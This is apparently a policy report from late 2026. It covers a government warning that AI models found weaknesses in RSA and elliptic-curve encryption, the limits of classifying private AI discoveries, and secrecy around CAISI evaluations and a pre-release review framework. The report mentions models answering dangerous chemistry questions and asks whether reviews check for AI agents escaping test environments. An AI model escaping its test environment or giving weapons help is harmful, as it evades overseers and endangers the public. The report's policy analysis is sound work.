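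Two days later the NSA announced discoveries that it didn't describe, and many people confused the two. The difference mattered because moving quickly to lattice-based standards might have been the wrong response if the secret discovery had concerned lattices. The American agencies had left this unclear. Whitehouse, a British official relying on secret American information, settled the question on Thursday by saying publicly that the discovery concerned other algorithms. The companies confirmed it on Saturday.

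NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, posted a statement late on 3 December, a day after the NSA's warning (NIST, 2026). Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the statement named no algorithms, gave no technical details and was not linked from the agency's home page. The NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, had become the most useful official source. As Soghoian understood it, the outside experts who knew the details had sworn to keep them secret and risked being cut off from further information if they spoke.

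Some company executives had received briefings and hinted at what they knew. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, confirmed on social media that the company had been "briefed on something". He advised people to assume that the problem affected anything that used RSA or elliptic curves, the two main types of public-key cryptography. Cloudflare was one of eight large technology companies that backed the government's advice that night.

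Investors had to guess, and Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The title comes from a US official, who also said that people didn't have to hoard food. Security experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still change their algorithms quickly.

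### How well did the early warning work?

The first half worked, in that two companies found something dangerous and told the government, though apparently no law required it. The government told at least one ally, and the NSA published its warning sooner than the companies expected, if VandeHei is right. Publishing that soon also counts against the suspicion that the agency only wanted to keep the weaknesses for its own code-breakers.

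But the case was unusually easy in one respect, because a remedy already existed. NIST had spent years preparing for quantum computers, and its new standards also protect against these weaknesses. This is a good argument for planning around consequences, as the British register does. A government that had planned for encryption to fail was better prepared than one that had planned only for someone to build a quantum computer. If the companies had instead found that a model could help design a pathogen, there might have been no comparable remedy ready.

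The agencies were weakest at passing warnings from the people who knew about the risk to the people who had to act on it. They seem to have had no agreed trigger for a public warning, and no single body took responsibility for explaining it. A hospital's IT manager could read on the same day that the matter was urgent and that there was no immediate threat. Both statements were reasonable, because replacing encryption takes years, but the manager still didn't know which systems to replace first.

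The cost of waiting depends on how long the data must stay secret. The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted information so they can read it later. The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this problem. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until an attacker can break it. Some data will be exposed if

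x + y > z.

If medical records must stay secret for 20 years and a hospital needs five years to switch, it is already too late to protect all of them against an attack within 25 years. Each month's delay in starting the switch adds another month of records that an adversary can store. If the companies first warned the government during the summer, the public waited between ten weeks and a little over five months.

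That isn't long compared with a migration that takes years, and the government had already set deadlines in June. The delay may have been worthwhile if officials used it to prepare. Yet when the NSA announced new measures for the same migration on 1 October, it gave quantum computing as the reason. Three weeks earlier, Pimpale (2026) had argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption, so an outsider had raised the general danger in public before the agency did. That doesn't show that the NSA was hiding a specific finding at the time, because the companies haven't said when they reported theirs.

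Since then, the NCSC has kept its 2030 target for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse stressed that its deadlines "aren't optional". Anthropic and OpenAI, however, which know exactly what they found, are bringing their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Their systems may be easier to change than a government's, but a company that can't see the evidence might still learn more from the 2027 date than from the official reassurances.

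### Quiet coordination or open research?

The case for handling such findings quietly is that an attacker can learn where to look from even a short description. Officials can use the time to write guidance, brief the companies that run the most important systems and warn allies. A pause also leaves less for a foreign intelligence service to steal, and as VandeHei notes, the developers are responsible for their own security. The market turmoil suggests how much harm a vague warning can do, and a more detailed one might have done more. Caputo and colleagues quote Jay Clayton, who calls cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security.

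Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing cryptography makes it stronger. People trust an encryption method because many skilled attackers have tried to break it and failed. If friendly researchers stop attacking, the weaknesses remain, and nobody can assume that only one country or a few laboratories will find them. Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument approvingly in their statement, though they have a commercial interest in avoiding a pause.

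The disagreement depends largely on how soon somebody else would make the same discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that anyone with similar models would soon do the same. The British AI Security Institute's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking also suggests a short delay, although cryptography may be different. If an attack needs an enormous amount of computing power, secrecy could last longer, because few organisations could carry it out even if they knew how.

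Both sides can agree to withhold the methods. A brief pause while a company improves its security would also make sense, since stolen findings would help an adversary more than findings not yet made. An open-ended pause is much harder to defend, because companies would stop learning which systems to replace while their rivals carried on.

Withholding the names of the affected algorithms probably achieved less. Post-quantum standards exist mainly to replace RSA and elliptic curves, so the NSA's advice already implied that these were the affected algorithms, and Prince named both. A foreign intelligence service could have worked this out within minutes, but a small hospital might not have known what to look for.

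## Can a government classify what a private AI developer discovers?

The US government usually can't classify something that an AI company discovers with its own staff, money and computers. In VandeHei's account of the encryption case, the government asked rather than ordered the companies to pause their research. The classification rules probably didn't allow it to do more than ask. Other laws do cover some private discoveries, especially about nuclear weapons.

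### The ownership rule

Obama's 2009 executive order sets four conditions for classifying information. The official classifying it must have the authority to do so, and must be able to describe how a leak could damage national security. The information must fall into one of eight categories. It must also be owned or controlled by the US government, or have been produced by or for the government.

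A dangerous AI finding would easily fit the order's categories of classifiable information, which include cryptology and weaknesses in infrastructure, but a private discovery normally does not meet the ownership condition. The order also bars officials from classifying basic research "not clearly related to the national security", so a new theorem about prime numbers might stay public even if a government mathematician proved it.

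The order was still in force in September 2026, when the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* objected that executive orders govern classification almost entirely and called for Congress to write the rules instead. A president could remove the ownership condition by issuing a new order, though punishing people who had never worked for the government would probably still require a statute.

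If a company tests an unreleased model and finds that it can break a widely used cipher, the result belongs to the company, so the government cannot mark it "Secret", however alarming it is.

If CAISI runs the same test or hires a laboratory to run it, the government has produced the result and can classify it. The company might then need staff with security clearances to learn its own model's score. It could still run a similar test itself and own that result, as long as it didn't draw on the classified one.

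The rules are less clear if the company takes its own finding to the NSA. The agency can classify any analysis it writes, but the 2009 order doesn't say when a document from outside comes under government "control". The White House's 1995 order, which the 2009 order replaced, defined control as the power of the agency "that originates information" to regulate access to it. The company's report wouldn't meet that definition, because the company originated it.

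Even if the NSA can classify its own copy, nothing in the order makes the company's copy secret. A company therefore shouldn't lose the right to talk about a discovery by reporting it, though its lawyers would be wise to get written confirmation of that first.

### What other laws reach

Four other tools cover some of what the ownership rule leaves out.

| Tool | What it reaches | Who can challenge it |
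|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Nuclear weapons and materials data, whoever produced it | Anyone the government sues or prosecutes |
| Patent secrecy order | An invention in a patent application | The applicant, by appeal to the Commerce Secretary |
| Export controls | Unpublished technology going abroad or to foreign nationals | The company, by appeal within Commerce; in court, mainly on constitutional grounds |
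| Contract terms | Whatever the company has agreed to keep secret | The company, as a contract dispute; cleared staff can also contest a classification |

### Nuclear secrets

Information usually becomes classified only when an official classifies it, but under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, some nuclear information is "born secret", with no official decision needed. This category, called Restricted Data, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*. The information stays secret until the government decides that people can publish it "without undue risk", in the words of the U.S. Code's *42 U.S.C. § 2162*.

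Zhang and Henderson point out in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the rule applies even to someone who has never seen a secret document. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, used public sources to design an atomic bomb on paper, and the government classified his work. Anyone who shares such data commits a crime if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop anyone who "is about to" break the law.

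In 1979, the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, claiming that it contained classified information. Howard Morland, a journalist, had written the article after interviewing scientists and Energy Department employees. The government conceded that much of the information was public, but argued that nobody had disclosed certain concepts together before. A federal judge in Wisconsin reluctantly granted a preliminary injunction. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

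An AI model could do what Morland did, but faster. Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that courts would hold a developer liable if its model gave out bomb instructions, even if the model had pieced them together from public sources. They add that a developer's own warnings about nuclear risk could help show that it had reason to expect harm. If so, developers have a legal reason to say less about those risks.

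Their prediction seems too confident because it rests on a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, which no higher court reviewed. The ruling also concerned a magazine, which chooses the words it prints, whereas a developer doesn't know in advance what its model will generate for each user.

The law also applies only to nuclear information. A recipe for a pathogen or a method of attacking bank encryption isn't Restricted Data, however many people it could harm.

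### Patent secrecy orders

A company that applies for a patent has to describe its invention to the government. If a security agency decides that publication might harm national security, the patent office must keep the application secret and withhold the patent. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* extends this to inventions in which the government has no property interest. A secrecy order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed each year, according to PolicyRisk. An inventor who violates the order can lose the patent claim and go to prison. The law also lets the inventor seek compensation.

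At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies had imposed 356 new ones in the preceding 12 months, up from 45 four years earlier. Of the 674 new orders over those five years, only 76 were "John Doe" orders, which apply to private inventors who aren't government employees or contractors, and none of them was issued in the most recent year. The NSA sponsored two of the 674.

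The Federation of American Scientists (2018) calls the John Doe orders constitutionally suspect because they stop private people from speaking about their own work. It adds that the government hasn't released its current criteria for imposing them.

AI developers can easily avoid the orders. A company that keeps a training method as a trade secret never files a patent application, and a mathematical weakness in a cipher is hard to patent.

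### Export controls and Bernstein

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, but they don't make it secret. They also apply to foreigners inside the United States, except permanent residents, so a company could need licences to discuss controlled technology with its own foreign researchers.

In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the control list, using a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. It exempted models with published weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would scrap the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 through a letter to the company instead of a general rule. Anthropic's customers had received only answers to their questions, never the weights, so it is doubtful that giving them access to the models was an export of technology.

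Export rules also have a large gap, because they generally don't cover published information or research that scientists intend to publish, so a company might need a licence to explain a technique to one foreign engineer but not to post it online.

The government used to be much stricter about encryption software, which it classed as a munition. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department said he would need a licence, and he sued. A district court held in 1996 that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the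 rehearing.

*Bernstein* is therefore not a binding precedent. A different appeals court's 2000 ruling in *Junger v. Daley*, another encryption case, still stands. The court held that source code is protected speech, but that judges should also consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

### Contracts and requests

A government can also secure secrecy through an agreement with the developer. If the Pentagon pays a company to test a model's use in warfare, the results are produced for the government, so officials can classify them. Under the 2009 order, a contractor who produces information that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The ownership condition still applies, so work the company funds itself should fall outside this rule.

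Security clearances can make it harder to tell a private discovery from a government secret. Some people who hold a clearance must submit their later writing for review. A researcher who hears a classified briefing on weak ciphers and then finds a weakness independently may have trouble proving where the idea came from, so an AI company might reasonably keep some of its cryptographers out of such briefings.

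Without an agreement, the government can only ask a developer to keep a discovery secret. In the late 1970s university researchers began to publish serious work on encryption, a field the NSA had largely had to itself. The government put a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but lifted it after a public outcry. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed a voluntary system in which authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication and the agency could ask for changes. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Many researchers took part, and the agency seems to have rarely objected.

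The weakness of voluntary review became clear in 1989, when the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher. Xerox held the paper back, but copies had already gone to outside readers. One copy reached John Gilmore, a civil liberties activist, who posted it on the internet. The paper wasn't classified, and nobody prosecuted Gilmore.

A dispute over bird flu tested the same approach in biology. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The US government had funded both. That December its biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the work. The journals delayed publication, and flu researchers paused similar experiments.

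The plan was to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them, but officials found no workable way to do this, partly because of export rules and freedom of information law. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months. The Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*, and he applied under protest and got one.

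Each of these requests gained some time. The government also gained time in the encryption case, though Anthropic and OpenAI say they stressed the need to move quickly. Asking a handful of AI companies is easier than asking a whole academic field, but a request to them wouldn't bind a foreign laboratory that made the same discovery.

### The free speech argument

If the government tried to force a company to keep its own discovery secret, the company would probably argue that this was a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

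Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply this test to a law that would classify AI research, including work done outside government. They expect such a law to run into legal trouble, and their view carries more weight because they support restrictions on dangerous AI. A court would want hard evidence of the danger, and they thought in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. By contrast, the government knew exactly what a hydrogen bomb could do when it sued *The Progressive*.

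The evidence is stronger now that AI has found real weaknesses in encryption people use. Even so, the government might have lost if it had gone to court in December 2026. Both the companies and the agencies had said publicly that there was no immediate threat to the public, and a judge applying Stewart's test would surely have asked about that.

Supporters of restrictions can cite two cases in reply. The judge in the *Progressive* case reasoned that free speech can't protect information destructive enough to end everyone's lives, and with them the right to speak. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban training for designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution. Mark and Scher argue that openly releasing a dangerous model would help such groups in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect because that law covered help to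 particular organisations, while a published model or paper is available to everyone.

Mark and Scher put more hope in approval rules, under which a developer would need permission to release a model. They think courts would treat these as a licensing system, which can be lawful if it has four safeguards:

- clear standards for saying yes or no
- prompt decisions
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

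They think Congress would also have to pass a new law. The arrangement that began in June 2026 would do badly on this list if it were compulsory, because the hacking threshold is secret and the framework is unpublished. Its main defence is that companies take part voluntarily.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials can't coerce private companies in order to suppress someone else's speech. If an agency asked a company to withhold a paper while hinting at an export ban, the company could argue that the request amounted to a prior restraint. It would need evidence of the threat, and it would have to be willing to sue an agency whose support it might need for its next model release.

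### Papers, code, weights and answers

A single discovery can take several forms, and the law may treat them differently. Suppose again that a model finds a way to break a widely used cipher. The company now has a paper explaining the attack, a program that carries it out, the weights of the model that found it, and the answers the model gives to anyone who asks.

The paper has the strongest protection because explaining ideas to other people is plainly speech. Mark and Scher think a court might protect a company's research less than a university's, but would still protect it. The program is also speech if people can read its source code, though under *Junger* a judge would take into account that it breaks ciphers.

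Weights are the hardest case. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect them, because they are instructions to a machine and nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say that the appeals court in *Bernstein* denied it protection, but the court expressly left that question open. Developers could also argue that they publish weights as a kind of scientific exchange, so that other researchers can study and change the model. Mark and Scher acknowledge the objection that a language model's function is to produce expression, which makes function and expression hard to separate.

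They expect courts to protect a model's answers as the speech of the person using it, even if the model has no rights of its own. The Supreme Court also recognized readers' rights in 1965, when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. But these protections would not make it legally safe to give out nuclear bomb designs, which would still be Restricted Data.

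For nuclear secrets, it may matter most whether the developer releases the model's weights. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if a company keeps a model on its own servers and filters its output, perhaps only the forbidden answers are born secret. If the company publishes the weights and users can extract the same information from them, the weights themselves might be born secret too. The government would then have a legal claim over files that thousands of people had already downloaded. Zhang and Henderson question whether restricting information is the right tool once ordinary people can get such models, and suggest putting more effort into preventing the later steps in making a weapon. Phillips made a similar point in the 1970s, when he hoped that a student's bomb design would persuade the government to guard its plutonium better.

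## What should the public be told about security reviews?

The US government usually can't classify what an AI company discovers independently, but it can decide how much to publish about its own reviews of AI models. Since June 2026 it has published very little. Officials can withhold a review's rules, its tests, its results and the names of the companies involved. They have a strong case for hiding test questions but a weak one for hiding the rules. Even so, by the end of 2026 outsiders could read descriptions of many CAISI tests but no part of the framework that governs the reviews.

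### Rules, tests, results and names

The rules for security reviews cover what a developer hands over, for how long, who decides and what happens next. The best reason to keep them secret is that a company that knows exactly what triggers a review can design its models to avoid one. Knowing when and where the government holds an unreleased model would also help a spy. But these reasons apply to only a few of the rules. If all of them are secret, companies can't plan, and nobody can tell whether officials treated two developers alike.

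Tests are different because a model can learn the answers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) points out that the federal highway safety agency crashes cars into walls and shares the data. A carmaker that knows how the crash test works still has to build a car that protects the dummy, but an AI developer that has the test questions can train its model to pass.

DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI, is a sensible compromise between secrecy and disclosure. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the test has 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale kept the questions private but announced the subjects, the number of questions and the overall results. The roughly 30 models it tested were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. They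 usually answered even when they identified that a question might be dangerous. Outsiders can debate these findings but can't check whether the questions were well written.

Jake Taylor, who helped to set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, wants more openness than that. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he calls for safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". This would work for tests whose answers a computer can check and that testers can vary endlessly, but not for a test built on an intercepted message.

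Criminals can use the results of a security review to work out which model to use and for what. This risk justifies withholding the results until the developer has fixed the model's safeguards, but it is a poor reason to keep withholding them once the model has been on sale for months. Without the results, a hospital choosing a model has to rely on the developer's own claims about how safe it is.

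Publishing the names of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would show thieves where they could steal it. The smallest organisation would probably be the easiest target. But keeping the names secret would prevent the public from checking whether officials gave out access as a favour.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. Officials were growing more worried at the time that models such as Mythos could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models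 and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but her statement didn't explain the pause.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical, but argued that published findings help outside researchers and the companies that build tests, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would still allow it to withhold dangerous details.

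Publication has resumed only in part. CAISI's report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, but it gives the developer's stock market value on 17 July, so this version can't have come out before then. UK AISI and CAISI released their joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on 23 July and updated it on 12 August.

The next day Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Secretary why CAISI no longer published anything about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). The GLM-5.2 report has no section on either.

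In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That overstates what happened over the summer, but CAISI seems to have published no evaluations since the Kimi K3 assessment. Scale, not the government, announced the DualChem results in October. On 24 November NIST published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure the help that AI gives people with dangerous tasks. The draft covers methods and doesn't include results for particular models.

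The exceptions make the halt harder to defend on security grounds. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, included for comparison the scores of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on nine benchmarks, two of them on hacking. CAISI had tested Mythos with some of its safeguards switched off. Officials who were willing to publish those scores can't think that every result about a powerful American model is too dangerous to release. A government that publishes mainly about its rivals' models also gives the public a lopsided picture, even if each report is accurate.

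Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials could alter or play down the findings to suit the industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more prominence and money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. A fixed publication schedule would help with the critics' worry, because outsiders would notice a missing report.

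### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. It did not disclose the document, the measures for judging models or when companies would start, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Officials met AI companies the next day to discuss the framework, Fortune (2026) reported.

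An unnamed official told Axios that things being unclassified didn't mean the government was "going to broadcast them to everyone". The secrecy became a political issue over the following weeks. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found the framework still unpublished in September, and Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still asking for it in October.

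The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* reports that the administration's defenders have given two reasons for the secrecy: national security, and that the document is still changing. The second reason is weak, because NIST published its November draft while it was still unfinished and gave the public 90 days to comment. The White House could do the same with the framework and date each version.

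The first reason may justify hiding part of the document. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". The executive order seems to make the same distinction, since section 3 uses the word "classified" only for the benchmark.

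### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act. The act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent requests to ONCD, the Treasury, the White House science office and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms of participation and the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. Its *Complaint* (2026) stresses that the group does not want the classified benchmark or the threshold.

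Ten days later ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. By the end of August no agency had released anything, and on 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four. It argued that it couldn't wait for an ordinary lawsuit, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and each release might pass through the secret process. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asked the court to make the agencies finish searching by 15 September and, by 30 September, either hand over the records or justify withholding them.

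The first release came quickly, in September, when the science office produced 132 pages. Protect Democracy shared them with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that nearly everything was blacked out. He learned mainly that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

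On 15 September the two sides filed a joint court report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms that companies receive when they join Gold Eagle, the documents naming the trusted partners, and the records showing the legal authority. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents "despite an agreement" that month. Such agreements normally commit an agency to search and reply by a certain date but leave it free to claim exemptions, so the refusal may not have broken the agreement.

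In a letter dated 30 October, ONCD said on behalf of all four agencies that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and the accompanying index, in which the government describes each record without revealing its contents.

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
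|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index reveals a little about how the reviews work. Officials were writing to AI companies about trusted partners by 25 June, more than five weeks before the date on the framework. The first message came a day before OpenAI announced the limited release of GPT-5.6, though the index doesn't seem to show which company received it. Bot Mutiny says the messages identify partners "cleared" for access to a model before its release. If that is right, officials were approving partners as well as being told who they were, a larger role than OpenAI has publicly described.

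The index lists no terms for joining Gold Eagle. Perhaps nobody has written any down, or they may be at CISA, which sponsors the website where people report flaws and which Protect Democracy didn't sue.

### What each exemption covers

Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified. In its letter, the government said release could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". This wording falls between the 2009 order's standards for "Secret" and "Top Secret".

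**Exemption 3** protects records that another law requires agencies to withhold, and the government relies on the 2015 sharing act as that law. A framework written by officials seems unlikely to count as threat information shared by a company, and a list of customers doesn't look like a threat indicator either.

**Exemption 4** protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The government says it took the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies gave ONCD. This is probably its best argument for withholding the names. In 2019 the Supreme Court made the exemption easier to claim, holding that it covers information a company normally keeps private, at least if the government has promised to keep it private too. The argument would fail for any partner that has announced its early access.

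**Exemption 5** protects internal government papers that would normally be privileged in a lawsuit. The government cites the privileges for communications with the president, officials' discussions before a decision, and legal advice. The draft executive order fits the exemption well because officials wrote it nine days before Trump signed the final version, and it includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. But the government also says this draft is the record showing the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle. If it has no other such record, the public can't see any document in which officials explain what law they are relying on.

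The framework fits Exemption 5 much less well. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that the exemption didn't cover papers a government department had exchanged with Native American tribes pursuing their own interests, because those papers weren't internal. AI companies also have their own interests, so the seven-page document is hard to call internal if they received it.

### How did an unclassified document become classified?

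In August an official implied that the framework was unclassified, but in October the government withheld it under the exemption for classified information. Bot Mutiny's account of the letter and index does not explain the change, and the administration does not seem to have explained it elsewhere.

Several explanations are possible. The official may have been speaking imprecisely, or about a different version. If a few sentences of the framework describe the secret threshold, those sentences would be classified but the rest might not be. Or somebody may have classified the document after Protect Democracy asked for it. The 2009 order allows this if the information has never been officially released to the public, but a senior official must direct the decision for each document.

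Each explanation is hard to reconcile with companies having seen the framework. Semafor reported that the White House had previewed it with a select group of technology companies in August. If it was classified then, everyone who read it should normally have had a clearance. If it was classified later, companies may still have copies they received before that. The 28 messages to AI companies raise a similar question, because officials can't lawfully send classified information by ordinary email.

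### How courts review a refusal

A court had apparently not ruled on the exemptions by 6 November, when Bot Mutiny published its account. If the case gets to a ruling, the judge will consider the exemptions afresh, and the government will have to prove that each one applies.

The judge can also read the documents in private, which would take a few minutes for a seven-page framework. Congress gave judges that power over classified records in 1974, after the Supreme Court had ruled that they couldn't question a classification. Congress overrode President Ford's veto to do so.

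Judges usually rely on a sworn statement from an official, and on national security they give it "substantial weight". They accept its prediction of harm if it is reasonably detailed and sounds logical or plausible, unless other evidence contradicts it or suggests bad faith. Under this approach, which lawyers call deference, the judge asks whether a well-informed official could reasonably expect harm and doesn't need to be convinced that harm would follow.

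In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington reversed an order to release a short paper setting out an American position in trade talks. An environmental law group had asked for the paper, which the United States had already given to the other governments in the talks. The trial judge had ordered its release because the government's fears seemed unconvincing, but the appeals court found that the judge had demanded too much, since the government's explanation was plausible. The appeals court's decisions bind the judge in Protect Democracy's case, so the fact that AI companies have seen the framework may not be enough to get it released.

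The official's remark in August gives Protect Democracy some evidence against the classification claim, but not strong evidence, because courts rarely treat an anonymous comment to a reporter as an official disclosure and the official said nothing about the contents. By contrast, senior officials had publicly described the reasoning in a secret legal memo about killing an American citizen, Anwar al-Awlaki, in a drone strike, so a court in New York ordered the release of parts of the memo in 2014.

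A 2013 ruling is more encouraging for Protect Democracy. The government had refused to release a directive on foreign aid signed by President Obama, arguing that it was a presidential communication. The directive was final, unclassified and widely distributed within the government. A federal judge in Washington ordered its release and objected to governing by "secret law". If the framework turned out to be unclassified after all, this ruling would be a close match.

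The government's weakest claim may be that it can't release even part of any record. Agencies have to separate what they can release from what they can't. In its original requests, Protect Democracy (2026) asked them to say how much of each document was secret and where. The 30-day period, the trusted partners and the protections for trade secrets are already public in the executive order, so seven pages on the same programme probably contain at least one sentence that could be released without harm.

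A judge will probably let the government keep the draft order and most of the partners' names secret. Protect Democracy has a better chance of getting part of the framework. But a ruling could easily take a year, and an appeal longer. The government may have rewritten the framework by then.

### Do secret rules favour large companies?

On 9 September more than 25 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. They included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories accepted that officials might have to withhold parts of it. But they argued that a framework known only to the largest AI companies could distort the market, help those companies influence their regulators, and entrench their models.

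Suppose two developers each expect to finish a model with strong hacking abilities in March. One has read the framework, so it knows when to ask for a decision, what paperwork officials want and how long they usually take, and it can promise customers a launch date. The other is a start-up that has read only the executive order. It may ask at the wrong time and lose two months while its money runs out. The first company may also have told officials at the August meeting which rules it found difficult, and seen those rules change.

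The administration doesn't seem to have answered this argument directly. Its general defence is that the framework is voluntary and serves national security. In August it excluded open-weight models from the programme, which left many smaller developers with no rules to follow. Only a handful of companies can train a model likely to pass the hacking threshold, and a start-up that got close could presumably ask to see the framework. Developers who have read the framework do have an advantage, but it probably affects few companies so far. It would affect many more if the administration extended the framework to open models, as The Daily Signal reported it was considering.

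The argument applies more strongly to customers. If officials pick trusted partners from the AI companies' customer lists, an organisation that isn't already a customer of a large developer may have no way to become a trusted partner. A small security firm could then compete for weeks against a rival without knowing that the rival has a better model. Protect Democracy makes a similar point about independent and open-source programmers, who have no apparent way to join.

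Investors also have reason to care because, unlike the companies, they have no idea how long the government might delay a company's next product. The complaint mentions reports that two leading AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Which questions could the government answer?

In an August letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified answer, "with a classified annex if necessary". This is a practical way to separate public information from secrets. Critics have asked many specific questions since June, and the administration could answer most of them in the unclassified part.

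| Question | Would an answer expose a test? |
|---|---|
| What does a developer have to hand over, and for how long? | No |
| What law does the programme rest on? | No |
| How do officials choose trusted partners? | No |
| May a developer share a model under review with a foreign government? | No |
| Does the review check whether AI agents escape from their test environment? | Only the subject, if officials leave out the method |
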